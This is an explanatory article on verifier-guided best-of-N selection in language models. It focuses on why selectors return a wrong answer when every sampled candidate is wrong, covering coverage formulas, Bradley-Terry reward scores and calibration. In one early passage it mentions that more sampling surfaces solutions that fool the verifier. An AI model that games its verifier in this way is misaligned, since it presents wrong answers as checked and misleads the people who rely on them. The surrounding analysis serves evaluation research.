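# Why verifier-guided self-correction in language models tends to return the least-wrong answer when every candidate is false

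## Generating, checking and selecting answers when every candidate is wrong

A language model produces text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a learned probability distribution, so it can give ten different answers to the same question. Some may be right and others wrong, so engineers often have a model answer several times and keep one of the answers. Each complete answer is a *candidate*. A *verifier* is anything that scores candidates, or accepts some and rejects others. *Best-of-N* means sampling N candidates and returning the one with the highest verifier score.

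*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the term *test-time compute* for the extra computation a trained model does while answering a question, and counts repeated sampling, longer reasoning, search and verification among its forms. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic describes sampling many independent lines of thought from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and picking one without knowing the true answer. The researchers used a majority vote, a second copy of the model that checked the work, or a learned scoring function. With the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model, Claude scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

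Generating several candidate answers and using a verifier to select one helps when at least one candidate is correct. If none is, the candidates form an *all-wrong set*, and selection can only return a wrong answer or no answer. Any answer it returns still has the highest score, and the verifier has often explicitly accepted it.

### From sampling to a returned answer

The operator first sets the number of candidates to sample, N, and makes the sampling random enough for them to differ. The verifier then takes the question and each candidate and outputs a score or a verdict. Depending on the design, the system may return a candidate, send the verifier's criticism back to the model for a rewrite, or stop without returning an answer.

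*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes parallel scaling, in which the model writes its candidates independently, from sequential scaling, in which each step builds on the one before. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, uses sequential scaling. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how its Generator writes a solution, its Verifier criticises it, and its Reviser rewrites it. This *revision loop* repeats until the Verifier approves or the attempts reach a preset limit.

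At no step does the system have the right answer to compare with. All its information about correctness comes through the verifier.

### Where the method came from

The method took its present form at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school mathematics word problems. The researchers trained a generator briefly on the training problems, drew 100 solutions per problem from it, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier on those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the system drew 100 solutions, ranked them by the verifier's scores and returned the top one. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

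A solution with flawed reasoning could still be labeled correct if it reached the right number. In tests with a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. The procedure also had no way to withhold an answer.

*V-STaR* (2024) calls Cobbe's kind of verifier an "outcome-supervised reward model" and the selection rule "best-of-k". Other researchers studied repeated sampling at much larger scale, or self-correction, in which a model gets feedback on its answer and rewrites it. In 2024 Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the self-correction literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that models improve their answers on general tasks when the feedback comes only from prompting a model. Correction did work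 where reliable outside feedback was available. They kept ranking methods separate from self-correction, partly because ranking assumes that the model produces correct answers with a reasonable probability, an assumption that has failed when every candidate is wrong.

### What the different verifiers put out

The usual verifier for computer programs is a set of unit tests, which run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each test returns a pass or a fail. A program can pass every test and still be wrong on an input the tests don't cover. An Anthropic engineer who had several copies of Claude work unattended on a software project wrote that the verifier must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

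A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a special language or rejects it with an error. In an example from *VERITAS* (2026), a proof that a prime p divides a^p − a, four of the first five attempts used the name of a lemma that does not exist in Lean's mathematical library. Lean rejected one of these attempts at its last step with the message "Unknown constant". The system then looked up existing names close to the invented one, and Lean accepted a proof that used one of them. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a 10,000-line proof built with two language models and credits Lean's core with a final guarantee of correctness that neither model could offer alone. The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean, so somebody still has to check that it is the intended statement.

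Reward models are neural networks trained to output a numerical score. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, as Cobbe's did. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and the system combines those scores.

A language-model judge is a general model instructed to assess an answer. It usually writes a critique followed by a verdict or a grade. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) had their judge end with one of three verdicts: correct, wrong or fixable. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 1 (incorrect) through 10 (borderline) to 20 (correct). An ordinary judge reports only the most probable grade, which left 27% of comparisons tied on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For example,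 a judge might give one candidate a 60% chance of grade 14 and a 40% chance of grade 15, and another a 60% chance of 14 and a 40% chance of 13. An ordinary judge would grade both 14, but averaging breaks the tie by giving them 14.4 and 13.6.

Finally, the generating model can check its own answers. It may criticise an answer in words, or the system may score each answer by the share of samples that agree on it. Zhao calls such voting a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution. It works when the samples contain different errors, but not when many of them reflect the same misconception.

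### One question, four wrong answers, two selectors

Suppose a model is asked how many minutes a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15. The correct answer is 215. The model produces the four candidates below, a reward model scores them, and eight separate judges accept or reject each one. The scores and votes are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Where it goes wrong | Distance from 215 | Verifier score | Judges accepting, of 8 |
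| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 216 | Counts both the first and the last minute | 1 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 225 | Finds 3 hours 35 minutes, then slips when converting to minutes | 10 | 0.55 | 6 |
| 275 | Forgets to take off the borrowed hour and gets 4 hours 35 minutes | 60 | 0.62 | 3 |
| 375 | Subtracts 940 from 1315 as if they were ordinary numbers | 160 | 0.08 | 0 |

A top-score selector returns 275. It would return an answer whatever the scores were, because any list of scores has a highest one or a tie that the system breaks. More elaborate rankings do this too. Kwok and colleagues, for example, run a tournament that compares candidates in pairs and returns the one with the best average result.

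An accept/reject selector tests each candidate separately. With a threshold of 0.7 it rejects all four and returns no answer, which is called *abstention*. With a threshold of 0.5 it accepts 225 and 275. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses a version that then picks one of the accepted candidates at random. Whether this selector abstains when every candidate is wrong therefore depends on the threshold and on how the verifier scores wrong answers. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. That makes sense when the aim is to maximise correct submissions, but for the person who wanted to catch the train, being told "275" is different from being told that no answer was found.

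In the FirstProof trial, Aletheia sometimes returned no solution and sometimes returned a wrong one. Feng and colleagues gave two versions of the agent ten research-level mathematics problems. Neither version returned a solution to four of them. The agent reported "No solution found" or ran out of time, and in one case the final judge rejected a submission as wrong. Both versions returned solutions to the other six problems, and human experts faulted three of the twelve. One was based on a misreading of the problem, one was critically flawed and one was inadequate. The final judge had passed two of these three as correct and marked the critically flawed one as fixable, and the agent then revised and submitted it.

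### Why a perfect selector still fails

For any method that returns one of its own candidates, Iyengar writes the chance of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The first factor, *coverage*, depends on the model and on N but not on the verifier. The second factor depends on the selector. In the train example, none of the four candidates is 215, so the first factor is zero and so is the product. A perfect verifier could bring the second factor to one on every other question, but here the best it can do is reject all four candidates.

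There are two ways to arrive at such a set. Write p for the *solve rate*, the probability that a single sample is correct. If samples are independent, N of them are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is small but positive, an all-wrong set is bad luck and more sampling will eventually end it. When p is zero, more sampling does nothing. Iyengar's formula for the accept/reject selector makes this explicit. Let t be the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. A single sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If s is above zero, the chance of returning a correct answer after N samples is

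S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

When p = 0, the numerator a is zero, so S is zero for every N. The factor on the right, the chance that the verifier accepts something, is still positive as long as f is positive. His formula for top-score selection is also multiplied by p, so it gives zero as well.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows the two factors in an experiment that fixed a pool of 32 answers from a small model to each of 512 GSM8K questions, then degraded the verifier in steps. With a perfect verifier, best-of-32 succeeded on 77.2% of the questions, which were all those with a correct answer in the pool. It failed on the other 117 or so, where every candidate was wrong. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduced success to 53.1%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 28.7%. At 50%, success was 21.1%, no better than without selection. Because coverage stayed the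 same, dividing success by coverage gives the second factor, which fell from 1 to about 0.69, 0.37 and 0.27.

Comparisons of selectors can exclude questions for which every candidate is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selection methods only on questions whose 32 samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer, because every selector scores the same on the rest. This is a sensible way to find the better selector, but a high score doesn't show what the selector does when every candidate is wrong.

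The identity assumes that the selector picks from the candidate set, but a language-model judge does not always do so. When asked to choose among candidate answers to questions about videos, it may return one that was not in the set. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) scores a right answer from outside the set as correct under one policy and as wrong under another, which treats it as solving rather than selection. The stronger of its two verifiers picked from outside the set nearly twice as often as the weaker one on one benchmark, and less than half as often on another. A rewrite in a revision loop also adds a new candidate. In both cases, the model makes a new attempt at the question, which may be right even if every original candidate was wrong.

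### Three meanings of "least wrong"

"The least-wrong answer" is an ambiguous description of what the system returns when every candidate is wrong. In the train example, it could refer to any of three candidates.

The least-wrong answer could mean the one *closest to the truth*, which is 216. Identifying it requires the true answer and a way to measure distance from it. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks where distance can be measured. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. Even then, the ranking can depend on the measure chosen. If we count correct reasoning steps, 225 is closer than 216. Many multiple-choice questions have no obvious measure of distance.

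It could mean the *highest-scored* answer, which is 275. Of the three senses, a top-score selector acts only on this one, and there is limited evidence that the highest-scored answer is also the least wrong in the first sense. Yao and colleagues discarded all correct answers and had language models of the time rank the wrong ones. The best agreement with the distance measure was 70.9%, where guessing would give 50%. When Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 compared answers in pairs, with no filter for inconsistent replies, agreement was 49.6% and 49.4%. Newer judges may well do better, but the usual accuracy figures do not show whether they do. For example, the 77.5% that Kwok and colleagues report for their finest scale is how often a successful attempt outscores a failed one, and it does not cover pairs in which both attempts failed.

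The least-wrong answer could also mean the *most convincing* one, which the most judges would accept. Here that is 225, which has sound reasoning until a slip at the end. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of them. Such answers are the hardest to catch afterwards because a second judge will probably accept them too.

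## How often a set of samples contains no correct answer

Sets of samples with no correct answer are much more common than one would expect from a model's average accuracy, because tasks vary widely in difficulty. On a 2026 benchmark of command-line work, a model that succeeded on about one attempt in five failed all thirty-two attempts on 44% of the tasks. If every task were equally difficult, thirty-two attempts at that success rate would almost always include a success.

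### From one question to a whole benchmark

For one question with solve rate p, coverage after N independent samples is

C(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.27 and ten samples, the formula gives about 96%. It assumes that one sample's success doesn't affect another's on the same question, which seems to hold. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed a log in which a small Llama model answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. Each problem's solve rate barely changed between sessions, and the remaining correlation within a problem was about 0.0007.

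With two or more samples, using a benchmark's average solve rate as p overstates coverage unless every question is equally hard. Suppose a model solves half the questions 54% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average is still 27%, but ten samples give only about 50% coverage, because more samples don't help with the questions it never solves. Bay and Yearick prove the general case. The function (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so its average over all questions is at least as large as its value at the average p.

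Iyengar shows the size of the error on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer for 96% of them. Using the solve rate measured for each problem lowers that figure to 61%, partly because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

### A worked example

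A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a spread. It gives each question a solve rate between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, α and β, set its shape and its average, which is α / (α + β). With α = 0.27 and β = 0.73, the average stays at 27% and the curve is U-shaped, with many solve rates near 0 and fewer near 1. About 39% of questions then have a solve rate below 5%.

For any Beta spread, Bay and Yearick give the chance that all N samples are wrong as B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. When α and β add up to 1, as they do here, this reduces to a product:

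P(all N wrong) = (1 − 0.27/1) × (1 − 0.27/2) × … × (1 − 0.27/N)

Each bracket is the chance that the next sample fails, given that all the earlier ones failed.

| Samples, N | All wrong, if questions are equally hard | All wrong, with the Beta spread | Chance that the next sample is right after N failures (Beta) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.23 | 0.3% |
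| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.12 | 0.03% |

The last column falls because the questions still unsolved after ten samples are mostly ones the model can hardly ever solve. On any given question, the model is as good on its eleventh attempt as on its first. Drawing ninety more samples produces a correct answer in fewer than half of the sets that were all wrong at ten. From there on, halving the share of all-wrong sets takes about thirteen times as many samples.

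The 2.5% applies only if someone knows the first ten answers were wrong, as the person running a benchmark does. A deployed system has to rely on its verifier to estimate whether they were wrong.

The Beta curve predicts 58% coverage at ten samples, close to the measured 61%. It also implies a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes of two attempts at the same randomly chosen question, close to Bay and Yearick's estimate of 0.48 for this model on MATH. The fit is worse at 10,000 samples, where the curve predicts 93% coverage but coverage in the logs is 98%. The curve therefore assigns too many questions a success rate very close to zero. Some of the late successes may be luck, since a short numerical answer can turn up by chance in 10,000 tries.

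Results from a small coding agent provide a rough check on the last column. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), the baseline agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Two modified versions then made 664 further runs at those tasks and succeeded in 10, or 1.5%. The agent's average success rate on the full collection of tasks was about 20%. *Contain, Conform, Compare* attributes the few successes to chance rather than the modifications, because a task with a one-in-ten solve rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs.

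### Current models on harder tasks

Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics. But they are also given harder tasks, and the same pattern appears there. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) ran two small models and the much larger GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks, 32 times per task. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four frontier models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking tasks. An attempt counted as a full pass only if it met every scored requirement. The table compares the observed share of all-wrong sets with the share the average success rate would suggest.

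| Model | Tasks | Average success per attempt | Attempts per task | All wrong, if tasks were equally hard | All wrong, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 72.8% | 32 | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55.1% | 32 | under 0.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 32 | under 0.1% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Bank-World, single-turn | 42.0% | 8 | 1.3% | 32% |
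| GPT-6.1 Sol | Bank-World, multi-turn | 42.5% | 8 | 1.2% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Bank-World, multi-turn | 36.5% | 8 | 2.6% | 24% |
| Grok 4.7 | Bank-World, multi-turn | 36.5% | 8 | 2.6% | 12% |

GPT-6.1 Sol passed more attempts than Grok 4.7 on the multi-turn tasks, but it never passed 11 of the 25 tasks, while Grok never passed 3. Sol tended to pass a task either every time or never, whereas Grok passed almost every task occasionally but none every time. These shares are rough because there were so few tasks and attempts, and the models would pass some of the "never" tasks if given more attempts. Even so, the gap between the last two columns is too large to be chance.

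All-wrong sets account for between under half and nearly all of a system's failures. When GLM-5.2 chose among 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1, its choice failed on 56% of tasks. No attempt succeeded on 44% of tasks, and GLM-5.2 missed a successful attempt on another 12%. On the easier TBLite, no attempt succeeded on 15% of tasks, and GLM-5.2 missed a successful one on another 20%. As the selector improves, all-wrong sets make up a larger share of the remaining failures. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) describes a puzzle solver whose scoring rule rarely discards a correct candidate. The solver produced no correct candidate on 26.1% of hard mazes and failed on 27.0% overall.

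### Why a second model helps less than expected

If one model keeps failing, an engineer can draw some of the samples from another, which works well if the two fail on different questions. On MATH, however, Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B correlate at 0.80 across problems, and that on 38 of the 128 problems each model succeeds less than 5% of the time. Mixing the models would have added 5 percentage points if they failed independently, but it added 1.6.

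Iyengar also derives the condition under which a second model helps. Whatever its overall accuracy, it has to do better than the first model on the questions the first would still fail after using the whole budget. A weaker model that answers some of those questions can therefore be worth adding, even when a stronger model that fails on them may add little.

These two models are old as well, but overlap also appears in a much larger and more varied pool of systems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues, each with tests that a fix must pass. Of these issues, 26 were not resolved by any of the 175 submitted systems, and 67 were resolved by fewer than 5% of them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports similar overlap on a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI sorted its collected runs into six groups, mostly by model.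 Of 290 problems, 165 were solved in at least one run, and 140 of those were solved by two or more groups.

There are exceptions. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system solved. In one Bank-World task, Gemini and Grok made the same incorrect payments in 15 of 16 attempts, apparently because they left out a $275 receivable. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol allocated the money correctly every time. One sample from Opus would have been enough to get the allocation right, while eight more from Gemini would probably not have helped.

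### Where all-wrong sets come from

A problem can be effectively out of a model's reach even if its solve rate is above zero. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The solve rate is then about one in a thousand, so ten samples would all be wrong 99% of the time, and an even chance of at least one correct answer would require 709 samples. Epoch AI also drew ten FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 had failed in 32 runs and tried each another 100 times without success. These limits vary between models and change over time. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at one Terminal-Bench task that GLM-5.2 solved 26 times. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a score of 87% for Claude Fable 5 on a corrected version of the FrontierMath tiers on which all models, across all their runs, had together solved 57% of the problems.

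Samples can also share a misconception. In a Bank-World task about returned payments, the agents had to credit a customer and collect two processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, including all eight of Grok's, they deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. Across the four models, 23 attempts left the customer with the same wrong total, $344.20 short, so agreement among the samples would have been a misleading sign of correctness in this task.

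Sometimes the question leaves out information that the answer needs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an issue whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An otherwise correct fix fails if it uses a different function name. In another case, the description covers one bug but the tests check for three. More samples help only if the model guesses the missing detail or learned it in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning used release notes recalled from training.

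When a question rests on a false premise, no direct answer is correct. If someone asks for the largest prime number, every number is wrong because there are infinitely many primes. The right response is to reject the question, which is impossible if the answer format accepts only a number. Detecting such questions is a separate problem from choosing among the answers to them.

Finally, everything in each answer may be correct and the answer still be incomplete. Suppose the question asks for all solutions of x³ = x, which are −1, 0 and 1. One candidate gives 0 and 1, another −1 and 1, and a third −1 and 0. Substituting the numbers back into the equation confirms every proposed solution, yet all three candidates are wrong. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) calls this a completeness blind spot, because checking what a candidate contains cannot show that nothing is missing. Long tasks produce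 many such failures. In Bank-World's single-turn tasks, 173 of 800 attempts reached the right main decision but left required actions undone.

A benchmark can also mark every sample wrong when some are correct, because its tests or answer key are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some of the 26 issues that all 175 systems failed probably belong in this category, so the 26 are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they seem. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous, but according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them. Part of the rise in scores since 2025 therefore comes from better questions and answer keys.

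### Why comparisons of selectors leave these questions out

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* scores selectors only on mixed questions, those with both right and wrong answers among the 32 samples, because all selectors tie on the rest. The verifier trained for the study chose a correct answer on 96.9% of 3,483 mixed questions from Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. That figure excludes the roughly one-tenth of all Countdown questions for which none of the model's 32 samples was correct.

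That verifier's training has the same gap. It used correct solutions and comparisons of correct and incorrect solutions to the same question, so it included no questions with only wrong answers.

Suvarna and colleagues count unsolved tasks in their success rates, but these tasks don't affect the paper's main measure of verification. It divides a selector's improvement over random choice by the improvement a perfect selector would make, and a task with no successful attempt adds nothing to either number. GLM-5.2 can therefore recover 65% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 even though the attempt it chooses fails on more than half of the tasks.

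Selectors tie on sets with no correct answer only because a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, a selector that rejects all 32 candidates is better than one that returns its top-ranked one. A comparison restricted to questions with both correct and incorrect candidates does not measure this difference.

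## Why ranking candidates cannot show that all of them are wrong

A selector can reject an all-wrong set only if it has some number that differs between that set and a set with a correct answer. A ranking doesn't contain such a number. Best-of-N always returns the highest-scored candidate, and it would return the same one if every score dropped by 500.

The scores could still reveal that every candidate is wrong if their absolute level tracked correctness. A top score of 0.9 might then indicate a correct answer, and a top score of 0.1 might indicate that all the candidates are wrong. Whether scores work this way depends on the verifier's training, and a very common training method for reward models leaves the absolute level undetermined.

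### The Bradley–Terry model and its free constant

The training data for a reward model often consist of comparisons. For a question x, an annotator sees two answers and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Suppose each answer has a positive strength w, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined:

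P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

Now write each strength as w = e^r, where the score r can be any number, and divide the top and bottom by e^(r₁):

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1.5 gives 82% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

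loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

This formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question. If we add to r(x, y) any number c(x) that depends on the question but not on the answer, the two copies of c(x) cancel, so the loss and the ranking stay the same. Zhao proves this and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each question. Since c(x) can differ from one question to the next, no single correction works for every question.

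Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores of all the items to add up to zero. If we did this with the candidates for one question, the highest-scoring candidate would have a positive score even if every candidate was wrong, unless they all tied. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, added a penalty on large scores to the Bradley–Terry loss to keep the scores centred around zero. This penalty does favour a particular level, but that level doesn't depend on whether any of the answers is correct.

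Their training data also contained no all-wrong sets. They sampled ten answers to each of about 32,000 mathematics problems and discarded problems where all ten were right or all ten were wrong, because those "contain no learnable signal". That is true for a loss that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, since an all-wrong set has no correct answer to pair.

### Two questions with the same gaps

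Suppose a reward model scores three candidate answers to each of two multiplication problems. The correct answers are 408 and 494, but 494 is not among the candidates, so every candidate for the second problem is wrong. Suppose also that annotators prefer 484 to 394 as often as they prefer 408 to 398, and that the preference rates for the other corresponding pairs match too. The scores are invented.

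| Question | Candidate | Correct? | Scores, model A | Scores, model B | Softmax share, both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 × 24 | 408 | Yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 78.6% |
| 17 × 24 | 398 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| 17 × 24 | 41 | No | −1.0 | −1.0 | 3.9% |
| 19 × 26 | 484 | No | 2.0 | −2.0 | 78.6% |
| 19 × 26 | 394 | No | 0.5 | −3.5 | 17.5% |
| 19 × 26 | 45 | No | −1.0 | −5.0 | 3.9% |

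Model B would be far more useful because, with a threshold of 1, it accepts 408 and rejects all three answers to the second question, whereas model A accepts 484. But the two models have the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the training data do not favor B over A.

The last column shows the *softmax*, a common way to turn scores into percentages. It divides e^s for each candidate by the sum of e^s over all the candidates. Adding c to every score multiplies the top and bottom by e^c, which again cancels. The 78.6% for 484 is its share of a total split among the three candidates. None of that total is reserved for the possibility that all three are wrong, so the 78.6% doesn't measure confidence that 484 is correct.

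### Tournaments and votes

Some selectors only compare candidates with one another and never compute a score. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) proposes a knockout tournament of seven matches among eight candidates. In each match, several language-model judges compare two candidates, each judge on one aspect such as logical soundness, and the candidate with more votes advances. This method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, compared with majority voting, a reward model, and judges that approved or rejected each candidate separately.

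A judge can also answer "no preference", because both candidates may be equally correct or equally incorrect. These answers count for neither side, and if every judge gives one, the match is decided at random. If every judge answered "no preference" in all seven matches, the tournament would still return a winner, with each of the eight candidates equally likely to be chosen. An operator could not tell from the abstentions whether the candidates were all right or all wrong. Guan and Du cite a theoretical guarantee for knockout selection, but it assumes that the generator has some chance of success, so it does not cover questions the generator can never solve.

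Majority voting has a similar problem. If eight samples split 5–2–1 among three answers, the leading answer has 62.5% of the vote whether or not it is correct. A correct answer that no sample contains gets no votes, so it doesn't lower the other answers' shares. An even split among many answers does suggest that the model is guessing, but Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrated Reasoning* that this signal can fail on the hardest problems. They sampled 16 answers per problem from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its wrong answers were diverse on problems of moderate difficulty, but where all 16 were wrong, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

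Combining votes with reward scores improves selection but doesn't solve the problem either. One combination that Montgomery and colleagues tested gives each distinct answer its average score minus a penalty for having few votes. With 32 samples per problem, this rule chose the right answer on 69.1% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 66.6% for voting and 60.8% for taking the highest score. It still returns the answer with the largest total, even if every candidate is wrong.

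### Scoring correctness directly

Developers can avoid the free constant by training the verifier, as Cobbe and colleagues did, to output the probability p that a single candidate is correct. The usual loss is −log p for a correct candidate and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

An all-wrong set is now useful training data. To apply this loss to the second multiplication, we use the sigmoid to convert each score into a probability that the answer is correct. Model A gives 484 a probability of 88%, and its total loss on the three wrong answers is 3.41. Model B gives 484 a probability of 12%, and its total loss is 0.16. B's loss is much lower even though the gaps between the scores are the same in both models.

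Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained verifiers of this kind for software agents. The verifier reads an agent's whole attempt at a task and outputs YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. This is also a softmax, but it is taken over the two verdicts on a single candidate, so every candidate in a set can score low.

A verifier that estimates each candidate's probability of being correct can, in principle, reject a set in which every candidate is wrong. How well it does so depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match the actual rate of correct answers, and a test of how well it selects candidates may not measure this. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the training data. With two successes per failure, the verifier's choices among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max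 resolved 71.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. With eight failures per success, they resolved 70.6%, but the average gap between predicted and actual success rates rose from 0.12 to 0.54. In another comparison, two verifiers improved selection by similar amounts (4.7 and 4.5 percentage points), but only one separated successful from failed attempts clearly enough for a reliable acceptance threshold.

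A verifier can compare candidates side by side and still give each one an absolute score. The verifier that Garg and colleagues trained reads two answers together but rates each from 0 to 10, and its reward depends on whether each rating matches that answer's correctness. If both answers are wrong, the reward is −0.21 for ratings of 0 and 0, −2.41 for 10 and 0, and −4.61 for 10 and 10. Before this training, the underlying model gave most answers a 10, and only about half the answers were correct whatever the rating. Afterwards, the ratings matched the actual share of correct answers much more closely, and the verifier was better at recognising when both answers in a pair were wrong.

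A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability of correctness. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) defines its verifier's score as the probability that a program passes all its tests, but trains the verifier with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same loss as scores of 0.6 and 0. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 limits how far they can all shift by the same amount, but still allows some shift.

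An operator with a Bradley–Terry model can instead collect answers whose correctness is known and fit a curve that converts each score into a probability of being correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends such a calibration layer for uses like safety checks. But a single curve works only if a score of 2 means roughly the same thing on every question. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines a separate curve for each question and assumes that the model has some chance of answering each one correctly. On a question the model can never answer, the true curve is zero at every score, so a curve fitted to other questions will be too high.

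### Raw scores do carry some information across questions

Because c(x) cancels, comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. The levels in a trained model may still be meaningful, since one network scores every question and what it has learned about good and bad answers may also affect the level.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They pooled all the responses, kept the 30% with the highest reward scores, and checked the human ratings of those responses. Because the pool mixed responses to different prompts, the level of each score mattered, not just its rank among responses to the same prompt. Six reward models selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. A random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the human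 ratings would give 3.73.

Part of that improvement comes from choosing well among responses to the same prompt. To isolate the effect of the level, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had other models write twelve reference responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average reference score from the scores for that prompt. This does not change the rankings within a prompt. If the levels had been noise, removing them should not have made the selections worse, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Two of the three largest losses came from models trained on pairwise preferences, which have the free constant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as judges, also selected worse responses after the subtraction.

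This is good evidence that raw reward scores are not purely relative, but much weaker evidence that a low top score identifies a set in which every candidate is wrong. Choosing a better-than-average 30% of a pool requires only a modest correlation between score and quality, and helpfulness ratings are not labels of correctness. The most relevant test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. All six candidate responses failed the strict check on 54 prompts, and all six passed on 218. Subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points, so the raw scores probably helped steer selection away from prompts where most responses failed.

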